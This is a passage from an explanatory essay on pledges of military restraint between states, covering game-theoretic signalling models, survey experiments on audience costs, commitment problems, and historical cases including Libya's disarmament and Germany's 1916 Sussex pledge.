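A sender is more tempted to break a pledge that is hard to keep, but a record of keeping it can also be more informative if aggressive senders find it harder to keep than restrained ones do. If a ban on missile tests burdens every government equally, a year without tests doesn't help a rival tell whether a government is restrained or aggressive. If the burden is three times as great for an aggressive government, because it needs the missile for a war it is planning, some aggressive governments will give up and test, so a year without tests becomes evidence of restraint.

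Suppose that a restrained sender always keeps its pledge, that an aggressive sender keeps it in any one round with probability 0.6, and that the receiver can see what happened. If the receiver starts at 35%, its estimate after one kept round is:

0.35 × 0.6 / (0.35 × 0.6 + 0.65) = 0.21 / 0.86, or about 24%

After two kept rounds, the 0.6 becomes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the estimate falls to about 16%. After three it is about 10%. A receiver that trusts the sender once the estimate is 20% or lower should therefore hedge for the first two rounds and then stop. It would need to hedge for longer if it could miss breaches. If it noticed only half of them, an aggressive sender would appear to keep its word 80% of the time, and the estimate would not fall below 20% until the fourth round.

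This all depends on the aggressive sender being tempted to cheat in every round. An aggressor waiting for one decisive chance, such as the completion of a new weapon, has no reason to cheat before then, so until then it keeps its pledge in every round with probability 1. With 1 in place of 0.6, the formula gives 35% after any number of these rounds.

How long such an aggressor will wait depends on how much it loses by waiting. If it loses 10 a year by keeping the pledge and would gain 100 from the decisive chance, it will wait up to ten years, or somewhat less if it values the present more than the future. A pledge that is burdensome to keep therefore puts pressure on a patient aggressor only if the opportunity is far enough away.

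A receiver may face both patient and impatient aggressors. Suppose that, of every 100 possible senders, 65 are restrained, 25 are aggressive and impatient, and 10 are aggressive and patient. Over many rounds, nearly all the impatient aggressors reveal themselves, but the 10 patient ones remain among the 65 restrained senders. The receiver's estimate of the chance that a remaining sender is aggressive can therefore never fall below 10 in 75, or about 13%, which is low enough to justify trust. If 20 of the 35 aggressors were patient, the estimate could never fall below 20 in 85, or about 24%, and no record of good behaviour, however long, would justify trusting the sender.

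The receiver can avoid this problem if keeping the pledge removes the sender's later opportunity to break it. A government that has cut up its missiles can't fire them later. A company's promise to slow down if it gets ahead is at the other extreme. The promise requires nothing until the company is ahead, when breaking it may be worth more than ever.

### Risking a little first

Two suspicious rivals might build trust by cooperating first on something less important. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) models how this could work, and Kydd developed the idea in a 2005 book. His central condition is that trustworthy governments must be willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are.

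The model has two governments, each either restrained or aggressive. Each knows its own type but not the other's. There are two rounds, and in each round both governments decide at the same moment whether to hold back or arm. They see what happened in the first round before they choose again. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a version with these payoffs:

| | Both hold back | Only it arms | Only the rival arms | Both arm |
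|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained government | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Aggressive government | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Aggressive and restrained governments lose equally if they hold back and the rival exploits them. But an aggressive government that holds back also gives up the chance to exploit its rival, whereas a restrained government prefers mutual restraint to exploiting its rival. The restrained government is therefore more willing to risk holding back.

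In a single round, a restrained government would hold back only if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to be restrained too. Suppose the chance is one in three, so both sides would arm. Now add an earlier round with the same payoffs, multiplied by a factor representing how much is at stake. The next table shows the total payoff each type can expect from its first move, assuming that restrained rivals hold back in the first round, aggressive ones arm, and each side trusts a rival that held back.

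| First-round stakes compared with the second | Restrained government: hold back / arm | Aggressive government: hold back / arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 times | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.57 / 0.20 |
| Equal | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| 3 times | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.33 / 2.00 |

When the first round matters little, an aggressive government also does better by holding back, because it gives up a small gain now for the chance of a bigger one later. Its rival knows this, so it can't conclude from restraint that the government isn't aggressive. When the first round matters too much, even a restrained government won't risk holding back. When the two rounds matter equally, only a restrained government holds back, so its rival can tell which kind of government it faces. Two restrained governments can then safely cooperate in the second round.

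When t, the initial chance that the rival is restrained, is below one half, these payoffs imply that the first round separates the two types if its stakes are between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times those of the second. Some such range always exists, and on this basis Kydd claimed in his book that genuine security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range becomes extremely narrow as t falls. It runs from about 0.67 to 2 when t is one third, from 0.20 to 0.25 when t is 10%, and from 0.0200 to 0.0204 when t is 1%. No government can measure what is at stake for its rival that precisely, so the range may be useless in practice to very suspicious governments.

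At higher levels of trust, the signal can become unnecessary. If t is above one half and the first round is fairly unimportant, both types hold back in that round, so the governments learn nothing about each other. In the second round, a restrained government holds back again despite the risk, and an aggressive one arms to exploit that restraint. There is also an equilibrium in which both types arm in both rounds at every level of trust, much like the babbling equilibrium in talk. Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic for governments that trust each other enough to cooperate.

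Acharya and Ramsay's pessimistic result does not contradict Kydd's, because the governments in their model can only talk, while those in his can act. Offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst of each other, object more directly that the right stakes rarely exist in practice. If being exploited would be dangerous, restrained states won't risk cooperating, and if it wouldn't, aggressive states will cooperate too.

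Reviewers of Kydd's book raised several other problems. Holding back in the first round of his two-round model is more a risk than an expense taken on mainly to impress a rival, because a government gains straight away if its rival also holds back. Governments in the model can only hold back or arm, so they can't adjust a gesture to suit a particular rival. The model also covers trust between only one pair of governments, and good behaviour towards one state need not reassure another. Kydd used the model to explain how Gorbachev's concessions reassured the United States, but a model with several equilibria can fit many different histories, so fitting this one is weak evidence for it.

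### Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University. In each game, the computer paired two players at random and assigned each a type, restrained or aggressive, that determined their payoffs. Players knew their own type and the chance that the other player was restrained, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. In the second round, two restrained players earned $1 each if both cooperated and 33 cents each if neither did. Between the rounds, players guessed each other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess. They could not send messages, so the experiment tested acts of restraint without pledges.

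Cooperating in the first round became a better sign of restraint as the stakes rose, as the model implies. Restrained players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If half of all players were restrained, as the design implies on average, an aggressive player was at least two thirds as likely as a restrained one to cooperate at the lowest stakes, and less than a fifth as likely at the highest. The receiver in the running example needs this ratio to be below about 46%, so cooperation would have convinced it at the highest stakes but not at the lowest.

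Restrained players became less willing to cooperate when the first round was worth a lot, so trust was highest when the first round had an intermediate value. Pairs of restrained players cooperated most often in the second round when the first was worth 0.6 times as much, but even then they did so only a little more than 40% of the time.

The model implies far more cooperation than this. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust, two restrained players should always have cooperated in the second round. The highest cooperation rate for any combination was 54%, among players who knew that the other was probably restrained. When the chance that the other player was restrained was only one in three, restrained pairs failed to cooperate between 60% and 80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. Initial suspicion therefore reduced cooperation much more than Kydd's claim would suggest,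 although this is consistent with the useful range of stakes narrowing as trust falls.

Some players were more suspicious than the evidence warranted. Yoder and Haynes worked out when a restrained player would have earned more by cooperating in the first round, given how the other participants behaved. Restrained players in those situations still refused to cooperate 43% of the time. In one such situation, with high trust and moderate stakes, cooperating in the first round would have earned them 91 cents on average, while refusing earned 65.

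Dislike of risk could explain some of these refusals, but the players' guesses suggest that pessimism also contributed. When the other player cooperated, those who had refused rated that player 19 percentage points more likely to be restrained than before, compared with 25 points among those who had cooperated. Those who had refused also guessed the other player's type correctly less often (65% of the time, against 79%). Players' behaviour changed little as they gained experience during a session.

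Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of what rational states must do but may describe how some people think. Experienced officials might respond more rationally than students, but the students knew the exact odds and everyone's payoffs, which officials have to guess. A government that wants to reassure its rival may have to offer more than the model requires, because it can't tell beforehand whether the person judging its first concession is one of the pessimists.

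## Who punishes a broken promise of restraint

A penalty for breaking a pledge can restrain even an aggressive government, but somebody has to impose it. When a leader promises restraint in public, voters and foreign governments also hear the promise and may punish the leader for breaking it. This reassures a rival only if an audience would notice and punish a breach, and the rival expects it to. The leader must expect the punishment too, because otherwise it can't influence the decision to keep the promise.

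In the earlier example, a penalty of 60 for every breach lowered the chance of cheating to 14%. If audiences noticed and punished only half of breaches, the expected penalty would be 30. That would restrain three in ten aggressive governments instead of six, the chance of cheating would be about 25%, and the receiver would keep hedging. With a penalty of 60, audiences would have to punish a little over 70% of breaches to justify the receiver's trust.

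### Voters at home

Political scientists call these penalties audience costs, and have mostly studied them in connection with threats. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro point out in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that a model of assurances by Kydd and McManus assumes leaders are also punished at home for breaking promises of restraint. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested whether leaders are punished for this in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). Their opening example is Abraham Lincoln, who declared in his first inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, and within months was planning an attack on Southern forces in Virginia. They call this "backing into" a conflict.

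An experiment in the summer of 2014 recruited 2,226 Americans online and told them all that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour. The president either said that the United States would stay out or threatened to send troops against the invader, and then either sent troops or didn't. Some participants who read that the president changed course also read that the president had received new information supporting the change and that military experts agreed with it.

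| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| "We will stay out" | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| "We will send troops" | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| "We will send troops" | Sent troops | 53% | – |

Levy and colleagues compared presidents who took the same action in the end, to separate the effect of breaking one's word from the effect of the policy. A president who sent troops after promising to stay out had 12 points less support than one who had said all along that troops would go. Abandoning a threat reduced support by 22 points. In a similar experiment published in 2017, Quek also found that people punish a leader for violating a commitment to peace.

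The 12-point penalty was not measured precisely, with a margin of error from 4 to 19 points, and it may not be stable. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and reported in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) that participants still punished abandoned threats but no longer punished broken promises to stay out. They suggest that the theory may overstate how much people care about consistency, or that people care about it only at some times and in some circumstances. A rival can't rely much on a penalty that appeared in two experiments but not in a third.

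Even in 2014, the penalty for breaking the promise almost vanished when the president had new information. Approval was then 51%, statistically indistinguishable from the 53% for a president who had been consistent. A follow-up survey tested fresh intelligence and expert agreement separately, and each softened the reaction. An aggressive government can prepare this kind of excuse in advance, and voters can't inspect secret intelligence. Real voters might be harder to satisfy, though, because participants were told as a fact that the information existed, while voters would only have the president's word for it.

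### When voters gain from the breach

The president in this experiment breaks a promise in order to help a country under attack, and participants never learn how the intervention turns out. A rival usually fears instead that the sender will wait until it is ahead and then take something its own voters would be glad to have.

There is reason to expect those voters to be lenient. In the experiment, new information, including that intervening served American interests, wiped out nearly all of the penalty. In international crises since 1945, domestic publics also seem generally to have cared more about a policy's results than about whether their leader's actions matched earlier statements.

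Voters might still punish a profitable breach to protect their country's reputation for honesty. Guisinger and Smith argued in 2002, as Levy and colleagues summarise it, that a country needs this reputation when it negotiates, so its citizens punish leaders who damage it. In Ashworth and Ramsay's model, from *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*, even citizens who don't value consistency for its own sake do best by always punishing leaders who start a crisis and then back down.

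Their model is about threats, but a similar argument might apply to promises. If a rival disarms only because it expects the sender's voters to punish a breach, the voters benefit from a reputation for punishing breaches. But once a breach has happened, they already have the gains from it, so they would punish the leader only if they cared more about being trusted next time than about those gains.

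When the president in the 2014 experiment broke the promise to stay out, the share of participants who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American promises rose by more than 30 points, about as much as when the president abandoned a threat. Most people who saw this damage apparently didn't hold it against the president. Approval fell by only 12 points, and the share calling the president incompetent rose by 8.

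### What a good name is worth abroad

Foreign governments can punish a state that breaks its promise by refusing to believe it later. Cebul and colleagues summarise Sartori's 2005 theory of diplomacy, which builds on this idea. Governments value a reputation for honesty because it makes their threats believable. A government that lies risks failing to deter a later attack, so its statements can carry information even though making them requires no sacrifice. Cebul and colleagues extend the argument to assurances. A state that may want more concessions later has a reason not to exploit a rival that has just made one.

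This reason is stronger the more a government cares about the future. Suppose breaking a pledge would bring a gain of 50, and a good name is worth 10 a year from next year on. A government that values each year at 90% of the one before would lose 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90, so it keeps its word. At 80%, the loss adds up to only 40, so it breaks the pledge. The more patient government would break it too if other countries forgot the breach after three years, because it would then lose only about 24. Cebul and colleagues accept that reputations fade as past behaviour becomes less informative.

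A reputation for restraint differs somewhat from a reputation for honesty, since a state caught bluffing may still have kept every agreement it made. A record of restraint can reassure a rival because the state fears losing its reputation, and also because the record is evidence of what the state wants. After defeating Austria and France, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck took no Austrian territory and committed Germany to a series of treaties. Cebul and colleagues credit this policy with calming Germany's neighbours for a time and delaying an alliance between France and Russia.

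Powerful states often fail to get their way by threats. One explanation is that their threats are believable but their assurances are not. A strong state would probably win a war, so it has less reason to stop after its first demand, and a target that expects further demands gains little by giving in to the first. A record of restraint could make the state's assurances more believable without weakening its threats.

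They tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 people chosen to represent the American public. Participants took the role of policy adviser in an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. Experts in the story take this phrase to mean provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

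Cebul and colleagues randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had respected a 2020 agreement to divide another island chain with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. The table shows their answers as scores from 0 to 4, where a higher score means more belief in what China said.

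| | Belief in China's assurance | Belief in China's threat |
|---|---|---|
| United States stronger | 1.99 | 1.78 |
| China stronger | 1.81 | 2.18 |
| China had pressed Vietnam for more | 1.72 | 1.99 |
| China had kept its deal with Vietnam | 2.06 | 1.98 |

Greater power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less so, though the effect on the threat was about twice as large. Past restraint made the assurance more believable, and did so about as much when China was the stronger side as when it was the weaker. It did not change how believable the threat was.

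Both facts also affected what participants advised, on a four-step scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. They were about 13% less willing to resist when China had kept its earlier deal, and they were also less willing to resist a stronger China. A statistical breakdown suggested that weaker belief in China's assurance made people more willing to resist, but that stronger belief in its threat reduced their willingness by more. This assumes that no hidden factor affects both beliefs and advice, and Cebul and colleagues say they can't rule one out. They also expect the balance to differ where threats are already highly believable, because extra power would then add little to the threat but still weaken the assurance.

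A good record improved China's credibility, but not to a high level. Even when China had kept its past deal, participants gave a score of about 2, which means they thought a challenge was as likely as not. The scores don't convert exactly into probabilities, but the receiver in the running example would need to be much more confident than that. Participants read about only one past agreement, though, and a longer record might persuade them more.

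Every participant read the same assurance, so the experiment shows what made people believe it but not how much the Chinese leader gained by offering it. It also doesn't isolate the effect of a broken promise. In scenarios where China pressed Vietnam for more, it both broke a deal and acted aggressively, and people might distrust an aggressive state even if it had never promised anything.

An experiment in May 2024 avoided this problem by keeping the behaviour the same and changing only whether it broke a promise. Its 1,515 American participants read that China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup some time in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup could be seen as breaking that country's earlier commitment, to a peaceful rise for China or military restraint for Japan. All participants then rated from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to believe the country's commitments in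 future.

Mentioning the commitment lowered China's score by 0.40 points, and the share of respondents likely to believe China fell by 18 percentage points. Japan's score fell by 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share likely to believe Japan fell by 5 points, which could be chance. A broken promise can therefore damage a country's credibility even when its behaviour is no more aggressive. The damage was greater for a rival of the United States than for an ally, whose buildup Americans might welcome. This is some evidence that people judge a breach less harshly when it benefits them, even when another country commits it.

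A state that breaks a promise of restraint has most to lose if its allies turn against it, but allies may be the most forgiving. Its rivals judge it more harshly, but they already distrusted it, so it has less to lose with them.

Losing credibility also did not reliably harm either country in other ways. Participants were asked four further questions about each country: whether they supported its change of policy, would work with its government, trusted its government, and trusted its citizens. The commitment clearly reduced only three of the eight results, which were trust in each government and support for Japan's new policy. None of the four questions showed a larger penalty for China than for Japan, and participants were still willing to cooperate with governments whose word they doubted.

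### Who points out the breach

These experiments provide little evidence about whether an audience would notice a breach, because participants read about it in the scenario. Outside a survey, someone has to find the old promise and compare it with the new behaviour. American politicians and journalists have often done this with China's promises but rarely with Japan's. The gap between rivals and allies may therefore be wider in practice than in the 2024 experiment, where participants heard about both countries' commitments in the same way.

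The press matters because voters can't react to a breach that nobody reports. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) estimated audience costs for individual countries. They found that press freedom, the rules for appointing and removing the executive, and historical rivalries all affected these costs, beyond whether the country was a democracy.

The same estimates give a rival reason for caution. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that a country with higher audience costs is more inclined to start disputes, because it can count on its voters to hold it to its threats. They also found that higher audience costs everywhere would bring more peace overall, since countries would be less willing to provoke one another. An attentive public may therefore make a leader's promises of restraint safer to believe but also make confrontation more attractive to that leader.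 The 2014 experiment points in a similar direction, since participants punished abandoned threats almost twice as heavily as broken promises to stay out.

Wording affects how easily people can recognise a breach. Levy and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the lighter penalty for broken promises. The president threatened to act if the attack continued, but the promise to stay out had no stated conditions. Participants may have taken the promise to mean "at this time" and seen little inconsistency when the president later sent troops. Levy and colleagues propose comparing "we will not intervene" with "we will not intervene at this time" and "under no circumstances will we ever intervene", but did not do so. If they are right, a pledge that states what would count as breaking it exposes the sender to more punishment than a general declaration of peaceful intent.

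### What a rival expects

Voters could be ready to punish a broken pledge without their leader's rival knowing it. Takei, Moon and Imada (*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, 2026) tested whether people in a threatened country expect the other side's citizens to hold their leader to account. In October 2025, 1,404 Americans read about a dispute between the United States and "Country A" over an American base in a neighbouring country. Some read that Country A's leader had threatened to remove the base by force if the Americans stayed, while others read that the leader had made no threat. Either way, the Americans stayed and Country A did nothing.

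Participants then judged whether the people of Country A would approve of their leader's handling of the dispute. The share who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower when the leader had made an empty threat. The drop was 27 points if Country A was a democracy and 30 if it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before learning how the dispute ended, participants had also judged how likely Country A was to attack. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 22 points for a democracy and 24 for a dictatorship.

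In the usual theory, democratic leaders can make more credible commitments than dictators because citizens can vote them out. Takei and colleagues conclude that both kinds of leader can commit themselves effectively. But they asked about approval, and a rival could expect a dictator's subjects to disapprove without expecting the dictator to suffer for it. The threats they studied may also have been believable for reasons other than fear of the public.

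The experiment dealt only with threats, and people may not expect equal punishment for broken promises of restraint. Americans punished them less in 2014 and not at all in 2021, so a rival that expected a 28-point drop would probably overestimate the punishment. There is even less evidence on autocracies. Han and Fu, in *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, note that earlier work on China dealt with unfulfilled threats, and designed an experiment to ask Chinese respondents about leaders who escalate after pledging restraint.

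The Cuban missile crisis is a less encouraging example than the survey. Fearon used President Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade to illustrate how a leader can make it hard for himself to back down. But Takei and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics or did not understand the position Kennedy had put himself in. They caution that crises of this kind are a biased sample, because an opponent who can see that a leader will be unable to back down may give way before a crisis starts.

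Khrushchev was also a leader with advisers and an intelligence service, while the participants in nearly all of these experiments were ordinary Americans reading about hypothetical cases. Cebul and colleagues argue that using ordinary participants made their own test harder to pass, because officials tend to think further ahead than the public and so should pay more attention to what happens after they give in. A subset of participants who resembled officials gave similar results. Cebul and colleagues still accept that the effects could be larger or smaller among real decision makers. Unlike the participants, real decision makers would also have something to lose if they were wrong.

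Better evidence about leaders would not make audience costs useful in every rivalry. According to *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems*, audience costs reduce the likelihood of conflict only when a commitment problem is not the main obstacle to peace. In a commitment problem, a rival may believe a pledge is sincere today but still expect the sender to have good reason to break it later.

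## Why a sincere promise can fail when power or leaders change

Even a rival that believes a president's promise of restraint has to consider that the promise may not last. A leader with different aims may take over, or the president may keep the same aims but become strong enough to gain more by breaking the promise than by keeping it.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, distinguishes commitment problems from ordinary suspicion. Most accounts of the security dilemma attribute mistrust to motives that a state hides or may later change. In a pure commitment problem, as Fearon describes it, states understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, but the states can still go to war because at least one of them will have reason to break any agreement they reach.

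### When neither side has anything to hide

Fearon's argument about a rising power rests on five premises:

1. War is costly for both sides, so some peaceful division of what they are disputing would leave both better off than fighting.
2. No outside power can make either side stick to that division.
3. One side is about to become much stronger.
4. Once it is stronger, it can get more by threatening war, so it will demand a new division.
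5. The other side foresees this, and nothing the rising side can hand over beforehand would make up for the later losses.

If all five hold, the declining side does better by fighting while it still has the advantage.

In a simple example, two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a year. Both value each year's yield at 90% of the previous year's, so owning the territory forever is worth 1,000. A war would cost each state 100, and the winner would keep the whole territory. The rising state would have a 30% chance of winning this year and a 70% chance from next year on.

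A war this year is worth 600 to the declining state (70% of 1,000, minus 100) and 200 to the rising one. So the rising state offers to take only 35 a year forever and leave its rival 65. The offer is worth 650 to the declining state and 350 to the rising one, so both prefer it to war. The rising state sincerely intends to keep its promise.

Next year, however, a war will be worth 600 to the rising state, far more than the 350 it would get from the agreement, so it will demand more. A war will then be worth only 200 to the declining state, which will have to settle for 20 a year. Even if the declining state received the whole 100 this year, waiting would be worth only 280 to it, because it values next year's 200 at 180 today. That is less than it expects from a war now, so it attacks.

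A slower change in power would help, but more honesty would not, because the declining state already knows everything. If the rising state's chance of winning grew by four percentage points a year for ten years, it could prevent war by leaving its rival 96 of the 100 in the first year, 92 in the second, and so on. It would not need to promise anything, because each year's share would be just enough to keep the peace that year.

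Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in three situations. A declining state may attack a rising one, either side may attack to gain the advantage of striking first, or the two may be disputing something that makes its owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights. A state that gives up a weapons programme has a similar problem, because it becomes less able to hold the other side to its word. A state whose rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from advanced AI would have one too.

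A reputation for honesty can restrain a patient government, but it is less useful when the first betrayal may be fatal. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would like to shoot the other in the back. Even if they expect to be neighbours for a long time, neither could punish the other for a betrayal that killed him.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. European leaders held extreme views about that advantage in 1914, but had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks fear of a rival's growing power matters more, and cites historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Taylor may be right, but leaders who start wars have an interest in calling them preventive.

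Learning more about a rival can even make war more likely. In the late 1930s, British officials were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to find out. War came when the British became confident that they could not satisfy him. A few days before it began, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he didn't "see any way of accommodating him". Powell argues that Britain and Germany would probably have fought even without any uncertainty about each other.

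A state that can't rely on a rival's pledge may have to hedge for decades, and Powell shows that this too can lead to war. If the state loses 20 a year by hedging and again values each year at 90% of the one before, its total loss is 200. A war to remove the threat would look better if the state expected to lose only 150 by fighting it.

### How long a pledge lasts when leaders change

Changes of leader cause a different problem. Suppose the receiver in the running example is certain that the present leader is restrained, but expects a 5% chance each year that a hostile leader will take over and break the pledge. The chance that this will have happened within n years is:

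1 − 0.95ⁿ

The cumulative risk is about 18.5% after four years and 22.6% after five. The receiver trusts only while this risk is at most 20%, so the pledge can reassure it for only four years. If the yearly risk were 2%, the pledge would reassure it for eleven years, and at 10%, for two.

A receiver that already has some doubt about the present leader has even less time. If it puts the chance that the leader is aggressive at 12%, the combined risk is about 16% after one year and just over 20% after two.

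These limits matter most when the receiver can't easily reverse its decision. If it can see a new leader coming and rearm in time, it faces only a 5% risk in any one year and can decide each year whether to keep trusting the pledge. If it needs five years to rebuild what it has scrapped, it has to weigh the risk over all five years.

The calculation also assumes that every hostile leader would break the pledge. If only half would gain by doing so, the yearly risk would be 2.5%, and the rival could rely on the pledge for eight years.

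In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with the United States and five other governments. Three years later, a new American president reimposed the sanctions that his predecessor had waived.

### Pauly's assurance dilemma

Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that whatever makes a threat more believable tends to make it harder for the target to believe that giving in will keep it safe. He calls this the assurance dilemma. Consistent with this argument, greater power strengthened China's threat and weakened its assurance in Cebul and colleagues' experiment.

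Pauly gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies. The state making the threat may have other demands and keep up the pressure until all of them are met. Its ally or domestic hardliners may attack or impose sanctions independently. Complying may also require the target to admit to things that prompt new demands.

*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book, cites three counts in which American threats succeeded 18%, 29% and 31% of the time. The dilemma is one possible explanation for this poor record. Cebul and colleagues mention another, the argument that a very powerful state's threats reveal little about its determination because it can carry them out with little loss to itself.

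Pauly's main evidence comes from disputes over the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. The Iraqi case is especially useful because recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings survive. In the 1990s Saddam concluded that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions on Iraq. He told his advisers that it could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and stopped making concessions.

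Iran's behaviour in 2003 fits the argument less well, because Iran scaled back its weapons programme after the American invasion of Iraq even though nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that this was only a partial concession, since Iran continued some of the work in forms that were easier to deny.

The most detailed evidence that fear alone may not be enough comes from Libya. Pauly's chapter on the case, *They Will Laugh at Us*, describes secret talks that began in March 2003 between Libya, the United States and Britain. The Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, feared that admitting to a nuclear programme would give the Americans an excuse to attack.

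In October, American and British agents seized a shipment to Libya of centrifuge parts for enriching uranium. They told the Libyans privately and kept the seizure out of the news. Qaddafi's son later said this discretion had reassured his father, because the two governments could have used the discovery to justify a war.

On 13 December, American troops captured Saddam. The threat to Qaddafi had never looked more real, but he hesitated over an almost complete deal. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, called him and said the two governments "would respond positively" if Libya was open about its weapons and determined to eliminate them. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give them up.

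The order of events supports Pauly, but he acknowledges that there is less direct evidence of how leaders in Tripoli understood these signals. He also accepts that the dilemma does not explain Libya's defiance before 1998. Washington then wanted to remove Qaddafi from power, so he had no deal to accept.

Scholars also disagree about how much Libya was coerced. *The Libyan Debate* (2017) points out that the Bush administration issued no explicit threats and set no deadlines. Pauly cites some evidence to the contrary. Libya's foreign minister recalled that Algeria's president delivered a message from President Bush in 2001, saying that Bush would destroy Libya's weapons if Libya didn't get rid of them. But if Libya was under less pressure than Pauly believes, the case is a weaker test of whether threats undermine assurances.

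The dilemma applies less directly to a government that volunteers a pledge of restraint. Such a government can try to look harmless without weakening its position, unless it also relies on threats to deter its rival.

### Whether the West broke its word to Libya

When Libya announced its decision, Bush said leaders who gave up such weapons would find "an open path to better relations" with the United States. Two years earlier, the American negotiator William Burns had told the Libyans that Washington had no interest in regime change. The Libyans had asked for a non-aggression pact, but the United States never gave them a formal security assurance in writing. Britain did so in a joint letter of 26 June 2006, which Pauly quotes. In it, each country promised not to attack the other's territory or independence, or threaten to do so.

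In February 2011, Libyans rose against Qaddafi. *The Emergence of International Justice as Coercive Diplomacy* (Smith, 2012) describes the "brutal reprisals" that followed. The United Nations Security Council demanded an end to the violence and later authorised member states to protect civilians. American, British and other aircraft began bombing in March, and the campaign helped topple Qaddafi.

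Pauly says that both governments reneged. Qaddafi had given up his weapons, and Burns later wrote that he had kept his side of the deal on terrorism and the nuclear programme. On this reading, he had earned his safety, and the West attacked him once he was less able to defend himself. Cebul and colleagues say more cautiously that the United States "arguably" reneged.

The case against calling the intervention a breach is that the 2003 deal concerned weapons and terrorism. It didn't permit Qaddafi to attack his own population, and the intervention was a response to that new conduct. Britain's letter is harder to reconcile with the intervention, but its wording closely follows the United Nations Charter's general ban on force, which doesn't apply to action that the Security Council has authorised.

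This defence is more convincing for the protection of civilians than for the removal of Qaddafi. According to *The Air Power to Coerce* (2021), the UN's declared aim was to end the violence, but the leaders of the main countries involved also tried to make him give up power. That was the outcome the Libyans had feared most in 2003.

Bush and Blair had left office by 2011, and their successors seem to have overlooked the old assurances rather than deliberately broken them. Memoirs and interviews suggest that the 2003 deal hardly came up in President Obama's discussions. A few junior officials worried that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on. Official records may change this account, but if it is right, the assurances failed partly because nobody in those discussions treated them as a reason for restraint, and a penalty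 for breaking a promise can't deter leaders who aren't thinking about the promise.

In 2018, North Korean state media said the United States had "coaxed" Libya into disarming and "then swallowed it up by force". But Qaddafi's fate did not make every government refuse to bargain. Iran signed its own nuclear agreement four years after his fall.

### Germany resumes submarine warfare

Germany abandoned its May 1916 pledge of restraint in 1917, under the same Kaiser who had agreed to it. According to 1914-1918-online's *Sussex Pledge*, Germany had promised in September 1915 not to sink passenger ships without warning. It broke that promise on 24 March 1916, when a submarine torpedoed the ferry Sussex. After President Woodrow Wilson issued an ultimatum, Germany replied on 4 May that it had ordered its submarine commanders to stop sinking merchant ships without first searching them and giving those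 on board a chance to save their lives.

The reply contained a condition. *German-American Relations*, a newspaper report from that week, says that Germany would "reserve full liberty of action on the seas" unless the United States made Britain obey international law. Washington accepted the pledge but refused the condition. Its answer, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Germany (Gerard)* (1916), stated that responsibility in such matters was "single, not joint; absolute, not relative". This put the American interpretation on record but gave Germany no new reason to keep the pledge.

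The pledge lasted almost nine months. On 31 January 1917, the German ambassador told Washington that unrestricted submarine warfare would resume the next day. American officials learned of the change without inspectors, but one day's notice left them little time to prepare.

Germany held back its submarines to keep the United States out of the war, so the pledge was worth keeping only while German leaders thought it would work. Cebul and colleagues summarise an argument by the political scientist Scott Wolford that German leaders had stopped believing this by early 1917. In his account, Britain and its allies were so heavily in debt to the United States that German leaders expected the Americans would probably join the war to protect their investments, whatever Germany did. If Wolford is right, Germany could have been sincere when it made the pledge in May and still have had good reason to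 break it by January.

His account also resembles Pauly's dilemma. Wilson had credibly threatened to act if the sinkings continued, but the Germans doubted that restraint would keep the Americans out of the war, so they saw little point in continuing to hold back.

### Why the Cuban pledge lasted

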